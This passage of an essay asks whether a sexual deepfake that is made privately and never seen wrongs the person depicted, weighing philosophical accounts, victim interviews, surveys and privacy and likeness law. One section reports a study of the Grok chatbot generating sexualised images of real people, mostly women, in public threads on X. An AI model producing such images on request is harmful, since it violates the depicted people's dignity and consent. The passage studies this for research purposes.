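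Räsänen considers several ways to avoid this choice. One is to say that sexual fakes are worse because they damage reputations. Räsänen replies that in a deeply racist society, a fake of two people of different races talking could also damage a reputation, but we would blame the racism and not think worse of the video. Another is the philosopher Fiona Woollard's view that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen asks why it should, and thinks the best answer is that sex is special, which leads back to the same problem.

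But a decision can be special because of who gets to make it, whatever they choose. Voters can choose a candidate for a silly reason, or spoil the ballot, without wronging anyone. Someone who secretly fills in another person's ballot commits a serious wrong, even by choosing the candidate that the voter would have chosen. Similarly, one can consistently hold that people may treat their own sexuality as casually as they like and that others may not make the decision for them. This means someone can condemn sexual fakes without having to condemn OnlyFans, though it does not show that sex belongs in the same category as voting, so part of Räsänen's question remains open.

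Both of Räsänen's main test cases involve sharing the video, but the puzzle remains when nobody shares it. If one person privately makes a sexual fake of a colleague and another privately makes a fake of the same colleague eating an apple, people who think making the sexual fake is wrong will still think it worse than making the other. An account of case B should explain this too.

### A forged performance

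Kirkpatrick regards private fakes as bare wrongs, and so has to explain what authority the maker has ignored. The explanation starts from what people want when they present themselves to others, which includes being the only source of the actions that appear to be theirs. Kirkpatrick calls this an interest in authorship, and thinks that even people who care little about their public image have it. A fake makes a person appear to do something they never chose to do. Kirkpatrick concludes that people have a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of their face or voice without permission as raw material for new performances.

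The example called Pornstar's Deepfake separates this complaint from complaints about false or private information. An adult-film performer has made and released a scene. Someone has a body double re-enact it frame by frame, uses software to give the double the performer's face, and releases a video that nobody can tell apart from the original. The video accurately shows what the performer did, and the scene was already public with the performer's agreement, so the video neither changes the performer's social identity nor reveals anything new. If the performer still has a complaint, as Kirkpatrick believes, the accounts of de Ruiter and of Story and Jenkins cannot explain it.

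In Forged Cheque, A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A does, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The cheque states a true debt and B receives only what A owed, but B has still wronged A. Kirkpatrick adds that B would have wronged A even if B had died in an accident before cashing the cheque. B wronged A by bypassing A's authority to make the payment, and Kirkpatrick thinks that the maker of the copied scene likewise bypasses the performer's authority over their own performances. Labelling the video would not help, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible.

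The cheque is a better comparison for a video that someone releases than for the image in case B. B stole a chequebook and wrote a cheque in order to cash it, so even the version with the accident includes a theft and an attempted fraud. If B had instead copied A's signature onto scrap paper at home, admired the likeness and thrown it away, that would be strange, but it is not obvious that B would have wronged A. Someone who makes an image that nobody else will see is more like B in this version than like a forger, since neither tries to pass anything off as someone else's act.

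Kirkpatrick's account also has trouble with a private fake of a colleague eating an apple. The fake uses the colleague's face to generate a performance the colleague never gave, so its maker violates the same right as the maker of a sexual fake. Kirkpatrick could say that both are wrong but that the sexual fake is much worse, as entering someone's bedroom is worse than crossing their field. But that difference would then come from the sexual content, which is not part of the right against conscription. Räsänen notes that few people thought it seriously wrong to make a well-known fake video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti.

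### Haircuts, paintings and diaries

If people have authority over uses of their image, many harmless things might turn out to be wrong. Kirkpatrick considers four of them.

- **Haircut:** someone shows a hairdresser a stranger's photo to explain which style they want.
- **Oil Painting:** a hobbyist paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public photo.
- **Satire:** an animator draws a crude caricature of a politician doing embarrassing things that never happened.
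- **Yearbook:** someone looks at a public yearbook photo and uses it to prompt a private sexual fantasy.

None of these people asks for permission, and none seems to wrong anyone. Kirkpatrick explains the haircut, the portrait and the cartoon by distinguishing depiction from simulation. In depiction, the maker interprets the subject through their own perception and skill, and the picture is the maker's statement about the subject. In simulation, software processes the subject's features and generates a performance from them. People have authority over simulations of themselves but cannot stop others from interpreting how they look.

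The yearbook needs another explanation, because the person looking at it makes nothing. Kirkpatrick says that rights of this kind govern acts that people can regulate through shared rules, and that a private thought is not such an act. But someone who makes a private fake produces an object outside their mind. Kirkpatrick's solution to the pervert's dilemma is that only the fake, not the fantasy, uses the person's features in the outside world.

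The distinction between depiction and simulation works for caricature, but less well for paintings that look like photographs. Suppose a painter spends three months on a photorealistic sexual picture of an acquaintance, working from the acquaintance's holiday photos, and keeps it in a locked drawer. Someone else uses software to make an almost identical picture in a minute, from the same photos and for the same purpose, and neither of them ever shows the picture to anybody. On Kirkpatrick's distinction, the painter depicts the acquaintance and does not violate the right, while the software user simulates the acquaintance and does violate it. It is hard to believe that the painter has done nothing wrong if the software user has, and some people would find the three months of work more disturbing.

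Kirkpatrick might answer that a picture this realistic is a simulation whoever makes it, and does say that deepfakes remove the visible distance between the canvas and the subject's body. But then the test is realism, and it doesn't matter whether an algorithm made the picture. Another answer is that the painter wrongs the acquaintance in a different way. Before introducing the distinction, Kirkpatrick argues that a private fake expresses domination, because the maker treats someone else's likeness as theirs to rearrange for sexual gratification. The painter does this too. If this is the main objection to the image in case B, the objection has little to do with how the maker produced it.

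Software can also produce images that hardly anyone would object to. Someone who wants to buy a friend a jacket might ask an image model to show the friend wearing it, then delete the picture. Without the friend's permission, the model processes their face and generates a scene that never took place. By Kirkpatrick's account this is a bare wrong, but if it is, it is so slight that nobody would expect an apology.

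Written fiction is a harder test because words contain no face or voice. Suppose someone writes an explicit story about the same acquaintance, by name, in a diary that only the diarist will ever read. This is permissible under Kirkpatrick's distinction, since the diarist interprets the acquaintance through their own writing. But the story attributes acts to the acquaintance that the acquaintance never chose, which the interest in authorship was supposed to prevent. If that interest is as broad as Kirkpatrick says, it is not clear why it protects people only from images and sounds. Having a chatbot write the story makes no difference under Kirkpatrick's distinction, unless the acquaintance's name and life history count as features in the way that a face does.

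Benn's account treats the painter and the person with the software alike. Both made a sexual image and intend the acquaintance to be identifiable in it, and Benn thinks this can be objectionable even if no photo was involved. This is a more believable verdict on the painter, but it also means condemning private sketches, which Öhman was reluctant to do. The account doesn't cover the diary because the diary contains no image.

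Philosophers also disagree about how far morality applies to imagination. Cecchinato argues in *Double-Standard Moralism* that what people imagine through fiction is open to criticism, but by more permissive standards than what they do. Private diaries and sketches seem to lie between imagining and doing, because they exist outside their makers' minds but serve only to help them imagine.

Perhaps no single feature separates the wrongful images from the innocent ones. A realistic sexual image comes closer to standing in for someone's body than a sketch does, and a sketch comes closer than a paragraph. If the acquaintance's claim grows with this closeness, the image in case B and the photorealistic painting are about equally wrong, the crude sketch is much less so, and the diary is a marginal case. The jacket picture hardly counts because it makes no sexual use of the friend's body. This would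 also explain why sexual fakes seem worse than fakes of people eating. But it assumes that people have a special claim over sexual representations of their bodies, which is what Räsänen wants explained.

On this view, fantasy can remain permissible because people cannot fully control their own thoughts, let alone submit them to others for approval. If the acquaintance had a claim against being the subject of a fantasy, they would have authority over another person's thoughts. A claim against the file would be much easier to respect, since the maker can simply not make it or can delete it. So a fake and a fantasy could be equally disrespectful and still differ morally, because freedom of thought protects only the fantasy. This argument rejects Öhman's third claim by appealing to the limits of what people can demand of one another, as Kirkpatrick's remark about shared rules does.

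### Where the intuitions run out

This defence of fantasy helps only people who already believe that the fake is disrespectful enough to wrong somebody, and Kirkpatrick admits that not everyone does. Almost everybody agrees that an undiscovered rape is gravely wrong, but people disagree about private fakes, which some regard as fantasy aided by technology. Kirkpatrick calls this an "intuition stalemate" and aims only to explain what is at stake for people who already think that private fakes are wrong.

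That is a large concession, because most of the other accounts also depend on a judgement about cases like this one. Benn relies on the idea that sexual images need separate consent, but someone who thinks this is true only of recordings of real events can consistently refuse to extend it to fakes. Pornstar's Deepfake will not persuade anyone who thinks the performer's only complaint is about lost sales.

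The disagreement affects what people owe afterwards more than how they should behave. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the image in case B can still agree that nobody should make one, because no real maker can be sure it will stay hidden. But if the image did stay hidden and no longer exists, the sceptic will say that the maker took a risk that caused no harm, while Benn and Kirkpatrick will say that the maker still wronged the acquaintance.

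The table gives a verdict on case B for each account. Where an author does not discuss images that even the depicted person never sees, the table gives the verdict their account seems to imply.

| Account | Main objection to sexual fakes | Verdict on case B |
|---|---|---|
| Öhman | They belong to a practice that degrades women | Neither harm nor wrong in the single image, though the practice is wrong |
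| Philosophical Disquisitions | People share them and use them as weapons | Leans towards neither |
| Rini and Cohen | They give the maker virtual domination over a particular person | Harm, if the account extends to unseen images |
| De Ruiter | They portray people realistically in ways to which they would object | Probably a wrong, on the Kantian part of the argument |
| Story and Jenkins | Distributing them tampers with a person's social identity | Worrying, but perhaps neither |
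| Benn | They are sexual images of someone who has not consented | Wrong, with or without harm |
| Kirkpatrick | They use a person's face or voice to generate acts that the person did not choose | Wrong without harm |
| Räsänen | Lack of consent does not explain why they seem worse than other fakes | No verdict |

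## What victims and the public report

Philosophers who write about private fakes mostly test their theories against their own reactions to imagined cases, and those reactions conflict. Social scientists have questioned victims who discovered that someone had made a sexual image of them, and have asked members of the public how they would judge someone who did so.

For case B, this evidence has a limit that a larger sample can't remove. Victims can tell a researcher how much worse their lives became after they discovered an image, but case B is about whether an undiscovered image makes a person's life worse than it would have been without one. Researchers can't interview people about that, because the invitation would reveal the image.

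### Fifteen victims and ten makers

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen were victims, meaning that someone had made or shared a sexual fake of them without their consent, or had threatened to. The other ten had done one of these things to someone else. A recruitment company found the participants by writing to people in its database, so they are not a representative sample of Australians.

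All ten makers had also shared images, so none resembles the maker in case B. Nine victims reported that someone had made an image and eight that someone had shared one, so at least one must have reported creation without sharing. The researchers do not describe such victims separately. They also count sending an image to the person in it as sharing, so some of the "shared" images may have reached nobody else.

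Most victims learned of the image from its maker, or from friends and relatives. A stranger emailed one woman a link to a website where someone had posted the image of her. People who find out in these ways often learn at the same time that others have seen the image, or that the maker means to use it against them. Their distress can be a response to these discoveries as well as to the image itself.

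*There is nothing fake about the harm* by Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), a second paper on the same interviews, describes what the victims went through. Victims described anxiety, depression, shame and a loss of self-worth. One woman, whom the researchers call Stella, drank heavily. Several stopped posting pictures or withdrew from social life, and one said she now wondered why any partner would want a photo of her.

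Many of their fears were about who would see the images. Someone had set up an account in Taylor's name on a subscription site and filled it with fakes. When she told one of her managers that the page was fake, he said he had assumed it was her side job. Kim, who works with children in a small community, feared that somebody would report her. Ashanti dreaded employers' background checks and worried that the image might surface in twenty years.

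Not knowing who had seen an image caused distress in itself. Kim said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". She could neither prove that an image had spread nor take it down. Ashanti said the support she had wanted was to know that the image was completely gone.

A friend threatened to make naked images of another woman, Zara, and send them to other people. Zara described severe anxiety about the constant possibility that such images would get out. A threat like this can cause that anxiety even if nobody ever makes the image. Knowing about the danger harms the victim, as it did the colleague who began losing sleep after hearing of a file on somebody's laptop. In case B, the acquaintance knows of no danger, and none exists.

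Unlike victims of leaked photographs, victims of fakes also have to persuade people that the picture isn't real. Emilia found this emotionally hard because nobody knew that her photo was a fake. Stella did not want to explain herself to a male police officer and didn't know how to prove that the woman in the pictures was someone else. Her former partner had sent her the images and insisted that they showed her, adding that nobody else would be able to tell. Convincing people may not be enough. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers kept relying on a fake after learning that it was one. Three of the fifteen victims went to the police, who took no action beyond advising one woman to change her phone number and another to delete the photo.

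All these complaints depend on someone who sees the image, might see it, or threatens to show it. Poppy's reaction is harder to explain this way. She felt violated and betrayed, and spoke of seeing "something of me that wasn't me". The woman de Ruiter quotes reacted similarly. Poppy seems to object to the image itself as well as to its audience. There was an audience in her case, since the stranger had found her picture on a website.

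Nagel, and Gardner and Shute, argue from reactions like Poppy's. The interviews confirm that people react to fakes this way, but they cannot confirm that the reaction is reasonable, which those arguments also require. A sceptic about private fakes can say that Poppy's distress, however real, began on the day she opened the email.

Victims may also understate what happened to them. Talia and Ashanti both compared themselves with people who had suffered physical violence, and Talia asked herself whether a man who had never hit her was really so bad. Emilia called the maker's act a stupid joke that had gone too far. Stella said she did not feel like a victim because she had come to feel partly responsible for his behaviour. Flynn and colleagues warn that volunteers may differ from other victims, and that those who suffered most may have stayed away.

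Some makers of these images expected that the person would never find out. One man said his group had not really cared about a woman's side of it because they did not assume the images would come back to her. Another said that they hadn't thought about morals and that nobody was going to get hurt. This is a casual version of the sceptic's argument, and the men making it had already shared the images. The interviews can't be used to estimate how often victims never find out, because the researchers could recruit only victims who had.

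Some makers said they mainly wanted to see what the software could do, which does not fit Rini and Cohen's suggestion that makers want power over a particular woman. Others fit it well, such as the men who acted out of revenge after a break-up, and Stella thought her former partner's images were about control. In the 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues note that curiosity was rarely the only motive.

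### Images that nobody shared

Evidence about people who discovered an image that had not spread is thin, and the best of it comes from a survey on a broader topic. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. The survey asked respondents whether anyone had taken, made, stolen or shared intimate images of them without their consent, or threatened to share such images. Of the respondents, 22.6 per cent reported at least one such experience since turning eighteen.

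The researchers then asked these victims about their most significant experience, and 61.4 per cent ticked at least one harm from a list. A third of all victims reported damage to their mental health. Victims could also choose "other" and explain in their own words. Of the 274 written answers that the researchers coded, 74 per cent described no effect.

Some people gave the lack of distribution as their reason. A Dutch woman wrote that she saw no problem in the man still having the footage because he had kept it to himself. A young Mexican woman wrote that nothing had reached the internet or her relatives. A Polish woman, however, was terrified that the material would reach a "wider" group of people, which suggests that some people may already have seen it.

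The 74 per cent is not the share of victims who were unharmed, because the list had no box for "no effect". People who felt none had a reason to choose "other" and write an answer, while those with a listed harm could tick it. Most of the survey is also about real photographs and recordings rather than fakes. The Dutch woman's "footage" sounds like a recording of something that happened, and a man who keeps a recording of a former partner holds private information about her that the maker of a fake does not have. But she may at some point have agreed to the recording, unlike the subject of a non-consensual fake.

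Her answer is still good evidence that someone can discover an unshared image and be no worse off. It is weaker evidence that the man did nothing wrong, because people sometimes decide not to mind a wrong. Other respondents said they felt they had no grounds for doing anything about the image because the perpetrator had not distributed it. People can feel that way and still mind the image very much.

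None of these studies reports separately on people who learned of a fake that nobody had shared. The ten-country survey probably includes some. Its published results combine the harms from every type of abuse, but Umbach and colleagues asked which acts made up each victim's most significant experience. Someone with the data could therefore compare people who reported a digitally altered image but no sharing or threat with people whose fakes had spread. If the people with unshared fakes reported little distress, that would suggest that audiences and threats caused most of the suffering described in the Australian interviews. If they reported a lot, that would give Benn and Kirkpatrick some support, although a sceptic could still attribute the distress to fear of a leak.

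A study of people who never find out would need a different method. Suppose the police seize a computer and find private fakes of two hundred people who don't know the images exist. Researchers could compare those people's careers and health with those of similar people who had no fakes on the computer. They might find signs that some makers had treated the people in their images worse. They could not detect the unfelt harm that Nagel has in mind, so a result of no difference would satisfy the sceptic but not Nagel. The researchers would also be withholding something that most of the two hundred would probably want to know, which might itself be a wrong.

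### Counting the people who found out

Surveys that count victims have the same limit, because respondents can report only what they know about. Estimates for adults also vary widely, from about 1.8 to 14.1 per cent according to Flynn and colleagues. The upper figure matches an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom by members of the same team. That survey counted anyone who reported that someone had made, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered sexual image of them.

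The lower figure seems to be a mistake. It appears to come from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the same ten-country survey but looked only at deepfake pornography. In that paper, 1.8 per cent of respondents admitted making, posting or threatening to post such videos, and 2.2 per cent reported being victims, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent.

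Definitions account for much of the remaining spread in reported rates. In the ten-country survey, 8.0 per cent of respondents said someone had digitally altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual. The researchers then asked those people whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Only 1.2 per cent of all respondents reported that someone had made a deepfake video of them. The lower figure excludes people who appeared only in still images and people who couldn't tell how the video was made.

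Surveys of young Americans differ even more. Flynn and colleagues cite one by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, and one by the researcher Steel.

| Survey | People asked | Experience counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | Adults in ten countries | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them | 2.2% |
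| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | The same adults | Someone digitally altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual | 8.0% |
| Flynn and colleagues, earlier survey | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Someone made, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered sexual image of them | Just over 14% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Any experience of being the victim of a sexual deepfake | 6% |
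| Steel | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Someone used AI to make sexual images of them without consent | 36.3% |

The gap between Thorn's result and Steel's is too large for the small difference in age to explain. Flynn and colleagues warn that the two surveys used different methods and are hard to compare directly.

Some victims do not know that they are victims, which may also distort comparisons between groups. In the ten-country survey, 9.4 per cent of men and 6.6 per cent of women reported a digitally altered sexual image of themselves. Yet Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that women make up about 99 per cent of the people in pornographic deepfake videos online. Umbach and colleagues point out that women may be less likely than men to learn that they are victims, for example when men share the pictures privately to impress one another. Men who are blackmailed with such an image learn of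 it because the threat depends on their knowing. Neither explanation is certain, and the online videos may also show many famous women, few of whom would appear in a sample of the general public.

In the 2024 paper by Umbach and colleagues, 1.0 per cent of respondents admitted to making deepfake pornography and 0.7 per cent to posting, sending or sharing it. If everyone who shared a video had also made one, about three in ten makers would have kept theirs to themselves. The margins of error overlap, and some people share videos that others have made, so this is only weak evidence that the Australian makers, all ten of whom had shared their fakes, are not typical. People who agree to an interview about sexual fakes may well be those who have already shown them to somebody.

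Counting images measures the problem without relying on what victims know. Many requests to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the images it returns are public on the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A model flagged likely sexual images of real people and a human reviewer checked them, which left 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 per cent. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

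The rate may be small partly because the researchers took their sample after X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers and introduced measures against sexualised edits of real people. The requests came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. Most conversations concerned one person, and about 81 per cent of the people in the images looked feminine.

Fontana and colleagues report that 22.7 per cent of the targets were private individuals. This figure is much less reliable than the overall rate, because in a check the model assigned people to the right category, such as celebrity, content creator or private individual, only 52 per cent of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed. Fontana and colleagues think the true share may be higher, because the model placed some private individuals in other groups.

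Even so, these images are the reverse of case B. When somebody asks Grok for a picture in a public thread, Grok creates and publishes it at the same moment. The study shows that people use a widely available chatbot to sexualise strangers and acquaintances in public. The researchers did not examine private use of Grok or the targets' experiences. A woman whose photo a stranger altered in this way might never see the thread, and she would then be missing from every survey in the table above.

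### What the public condemns

Researchers can ask members of the public about hypothetical images, including ones that the depicted person never discovers. For *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham, Wei and colleagues wrote 18 short scenarios in which someone uses AI to make a video of the respondent, and asked 315 people in the United States to judge three each. Respondents were told to assume that they did not know the video existed. The maker was either an intimate partner or a stranger. The video showed the respondent in a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and the purpose was entertainment, sexual pleasure or harm.

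Across the 18 scenarios, a median of 89.5 per cent of respondents found it somewhat or totally unacceptable to make the video. The median was about 94 per cent for sharing the video privately, sharing it publicly or passing it on, but 52.8 per cent for seeking out a video that somebody else had made.

The gap between making and sharing is small partly because the researchers' summary combined "somewhat" and "totally" unacceptable. When they used the full five-point scale, the odds of a more favourable rating were about half as high for private sharing as for making. Respondents thought sharing was clearly worse, but most already objected to making.

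Twelve of the 18 scenarios were not sexual, and opinion varied a good deal within them. Only 32 per cent objected when a partner made a video, for entertainment, that showed them playing a sport, and 45.1 per cent objected when the partner's video showed them saying something. In the sexual scenarios, the lowest figure was 82 per cent, when a partner made the video for sexual pleasure. Kirkpatrick's right against conscription also covers the sports video, since the respondent never gave that performance, but about two thirds of respondents did not call it unacceptable. Kirkpatrick could reply that people often overlook slight wrongs or readily forgive them in a partner.

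The sports videos also bear on Räsänen's question of why sexual fakes seem worse than others. When the purpose was sexual pleasure, much of respondents' preference for the sports scenarios over the sexual ones disappeared. One respondent called it "really creepy" for a stranger to make such a video, "even if it's just sports". People seem to object to a sexual use of their likeness even when nothing in the picture is sexual. The survey does not explain why sexual uses matter so much, so that part of Räsänen's question remains open.

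Respondents' explanations sometimes resemble the philosophers' positions. Those who called a video unacceptable most often said they had not consented to it. One person wrote "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which is close to the claim that people have authority over their image. Another, judging a sexual video made by a partner, wrote "as long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok". A third disliked the idea of a stranger making one but, much as in Öhman's pervert's dilemma, added that they could not stop people from fantasising, or from writing a fantasy down or drawing it.

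People condemn some fakes even when nobody is deceived. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults, who saw non-consensual pornographic fakes as extremely harmful and mostly wanted to punish the people who make them. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, but it did make non-sexual fakes seem substantially less wrong. This suggests that people object to non-sexual fakes largely because they might mislead, and to sexual ones for some other reason, which could apply equally to case B. However, the study tested the effect of a label, and a labelled video can still have many viewers.

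*Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022) compared private use and sharing more directly. In two studies, with 290 and 364 participants, people judged the maker more leniently when the images were for the maker's own sexual gratification than when they were shared. People were also more lenient when the victim was a celebrity or a man. Participants with more psychopathic traits were more lenient throughout, and more inclined to make or share such images themselves.

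The ten-country survey had similar results. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents to rate various acts from −2 ("definitely should not be a crime") to 2 ("definitely should be a ..."), and the average rating for every act was above zero. Sharing deepfake pornography of ordinary people scored 0.68 higher than watching it, and secretly filming a real person scored 0.56 higher than making a fake of one. The last result is slightly at odds with Kugler and Pace, whose participants judged making and spreading a sexual fake to be as harmful as spreading real images. But Kugler and Pace asked about creation and dissemination together, while Umbach and colleagues asked about each act separately.

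Respondents in all ten countries also strongly rejected the statement that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), national averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8. The statement did not mention sharing the video. Of the items in these surveys, it comes closest to testing the premise Gardner and Shute need, that victims' anger is reasonable, and large majorities accept that premise. Most respondents had never heard of deepfake pornography or knew only the phrase, so they were mostly reacting to a description they had just read.

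None of these answers measures harm to anyone. Harper, who co-wrote the study on psychopathic traits, told PsyPost (2022) that the team had "not been able to capture the victim's voice". Even when researchers ask explicitly about harm, participants are guessing at someone else's loss. Brigham and colleagues' respondents judged videos of themselves, but they had to imagine not knowing about the videos, and they may have been unable to keep out the feelings they would have on discovering them. A defender of Nagel would say that someone who knows about a secret betrayal is in the right position to judge it, because the victim is badly placed to see that it is a misfortune. A sceptic would reply that people also condemn things that hurt nobody.

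People's guesses about harm also depend on who the victim is. Flynn and colleagues summarise a study by Eaton and others in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, whose participants thought that sexual fakes harmed men less than women, and Black women less than Asian or white women. Victims' reports give the first belief some support, since women in the ten-country survey were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health. Flynn and colleagues attribute the second to stereotypes about who counts as a real victim. To the extent that stereotypes explain the lower ratings for Black women, those ratings are weak evidence of how much the women suffer.

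## Dignity as the interest at stake

Kugler and Pace's respondents condemned sexual fakes just as strongly when the videos were labeled as fictional, so deception cannot be their main objection. Lawyers often call the remaining wrong a dignitary harm, the injury of being treated without the respect owed to a person, apart from any loss of money, health or reputation. Calling it a harm does not show that the person ends up worse off, which depends partly on what "dignity" means.

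### Standing, esteem and control

Dignity can mean equal standing as a person. In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks modern societies have given everyone the high rank that only nobles once held. Nobody can take this standing away, but people can act as if someone lacks it. Suppose a hotel manager keeps a secret notebook that ranks guests by race, but never lets it affect how they are treated. The manager still denies some guests' equal standing.

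Dignity can also mean the respect a person has in the eyes of others. The sociologist Erving Goffman called this a person's "face" and wrote that it is only on loan from society. A rumour can destroy it without the victim's knowledge, but only if other people hear the rumour. Killmister (2017) treats even human dignity as conferred rather than inherent. If a whole community confers it, one person's secret contempt could hardly remove it.

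Others connect dignity with control over how one is presented. This control differs from esteem, because even a flattering fake can take it away. An image that nobody else sees leaves control intact if control means the practical power to shape what others see. But if it means an entitlement to decide how one is presented, someone can violate it in secret, as Kirkpatrick holds.

In American tort law, which lets people sue for civil wrongs, some wrongs require an audience or the victim's awareness, and others require neither. Defamation requires that somebody other than the victim receive the statement, but the victim need not know about it. Civil assault requires that the victim expect an unwanted touch, but nobody else needs to witness it. Kissing a sleeping stranger is an offensive battery even if the stranger doesn't wake and nobody sees. Offensive battery is the nearest legal model for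 case B, except that the maker of a private fake touches nobody.

In *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts*, Sugarman and Boucher (2019) argue that these wrongs and several others are affronts to dignity, and that the injury is the emotional distress the attack causes. That describes assault well, but the sleeping stranger feels no distress before learning of the kiss. If distress is the injury, the acquaintance in case B has not been injured.

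### From privacy to property

The American law of likeness began with an argument about dignity. In 1890, two years after Kodak introduced a portable camera, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy". They proposed a right "to be let alone" that would protect what they called "inviolate personality". It would cover accurate portrayals of private life as well as false ones, so their objection did not depend on deception. But they mainly objected to publication. Goodyear quotes a Hawaiian newspaper from the same year that similarly warned that amateur photographers would catch people in awkward poses to be "laughed at by friend and foe alike".

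Courts first considered the idea in cases about advertisements. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902), a company had printed a young woman's portrait on about 25,000 posters advertising flour without her consent. She said the humiliation had made her ill, although the portrait was flattering. New York's highest court rejected her claim by one vote, and the next year the state legislature banned unauthorised uses of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade. People could now sue, but only over commercial uses.

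Georgia's supreme court went further in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance* (1905). An insurer had printed the artist Paolo Pavesich's photograph in a newspaper, with invented praise for its policies, beside a picture of a shabby man who had supposedly failed to insure himself. The court recognised a right of privacy. It reasoned that a man who learns an advertiser is using his face realises he is under another's control, a position it compared to slavery. This reasoning treats dignity as control over oneself, but it explains the injury by the man's knowledge that he has lost that control.

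The idea of property in one's likeness began with a dispute between chewing-gum companies. Baseball players had sold one company the exclusive right to use their photographs on cards, and a rival obtained the same players' pictures. The first company could not sue on the players' behalf because a right of privacy belongs to the person and cannot be transferred. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a federal appeals court therefore recognised a separate "right of publicity" that players could grant to others. The court noted that many prominent people, "far from having their feelings bruised" by exposure, would feel deprived if nobody paid them for it.

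In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser divided privacy into four torts: intrusion on someone's seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, publicity that places someone in a false light, and appropriation of someone's name or likeness. He thought appropriation violated a proprietary interest. Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 that all four torts protected a single interest in independence, dignity and integrity. Haemmerli (1999), in *Whose Who?*, notes that Bloustein applied this view even to the commercial use of a face, because leaving people open to such exploitation would demean them.

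The disagreement matters for case B. Under Prosser's scheme, only appropriation could apply, because the maker has entered no private place, disclosed nothing and given nobody a false impression. Under Bloustein's view, we can ask directly whether the image demeans the acquaintance. Most American courts followed Prosser. In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, Post and Rothman (2020) point out that the usual definition of appropriation does not identify the interest the tort protects. Read literally, that definition would make biographers and newspapers liable, since they benefit from using people's names.

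The Supreme Court's only direct ruling on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), strengthened the property view. Hugo Zacchini performed a human cannonball act that lasted about fifteen seconds. A television station filmed it at an Ohio fair despite his objection and showed it on the evening news. The Court compared Ohio's right of publicity to patent and copyright and said that the right had "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". Post and Rothman argue that the case was about a performance, which is separate from the performer's identity, just as a novel is separate from its author. If they are right, *Zacchini* gives little support for treating a face as property.

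Jennifer Rothman, who has written a history of the right of publicity, wants to return it to its roots in privacy and dignity. Lemley (2019) agrees that the modern right is too broad, but argues that its history offers little help in narrowing it because the early right of privacy was itself a property right. Whether the right protects dignity or property still matters, because *Haelan* allowed people to transfer it to a company. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* quotes Rothman's warning that a bill before Congress, the NO FAKES Act, could let someone's digital replica appear in pornography without their "real awareness" that they had authorised it.

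### Protection without a market

Continental European law developed differently. In 1898 two photographers broke into the room where the German statesman Otto von Bismarck lay dead and photographed his body. A 1907 statute then barred people from distributing or publicly displaying a portrait without the subject's consent. The ban covered both commercial and noncommercial uses, with exceptions such as pictures of figures of contemporary history. After the Second World War, Germany's highest civil court derived a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom.

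In a 1958 case, a German appeal court distinguished an injury to dignity from a lost licence fee. A brewery owner who competed as a show jumper had found his picture on posters advertising a supposed sexual tonic. A lower court awarded him the fee he could have charged for the picture. The appeal court objected that he would never have licensed it for that purpose, and that pretending otherwise would insult him again. It upheld the same sum, 10,000 marks, as compensation for the injury to his personality. French courts similarly award compensation for a violation of private life without proof of further loss.

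A law that does not require commercial use may still require that the image be shown to someone. Germany's 1907 statute, for example, would not cover an image that its maker never shows. Personality rights can reach further, and the European Court of Human Rights has upheld a complaint about unpublished photographs of a newborn baby. English law lies somewhere in between. Moosavian argues that its tort of misuse of private information could develop to cover intrusive deepfakes, but that the courts must first clarify whether they fully accept the continental approach.

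### Whose dignity, and against what

Haemmerli offers a philosophical basis for a broader American right. In Haemmerli's example, a car company advertises with genuine photographs of the actor Eddie Murphy driving one of its cars, and a professor says that Murphy could only want money. Haemmerli answers that Murphy might dislike the advertisement or simply not want to appear, and that the choice is his because he is a human being. The right therefore belongs to everyone, whereas a right based on the labour of becoming famous favours celebrities.

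Haemmerli draws on Immanuel Kant, but still calls this a property right that people may sell. Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced, from things with dignity, which cannot. A right that can be sold can be reconciled with this distinction if a person sells permission for a use but keeps the authority to give permission. That works for a single advertisement, but less well for a contract that gives a company lasting control over someone's replica. Haemmerli's right also concerns commercial exploitation, so it would not cover the acquaintance in case B, though the reasoning behind it might support them.

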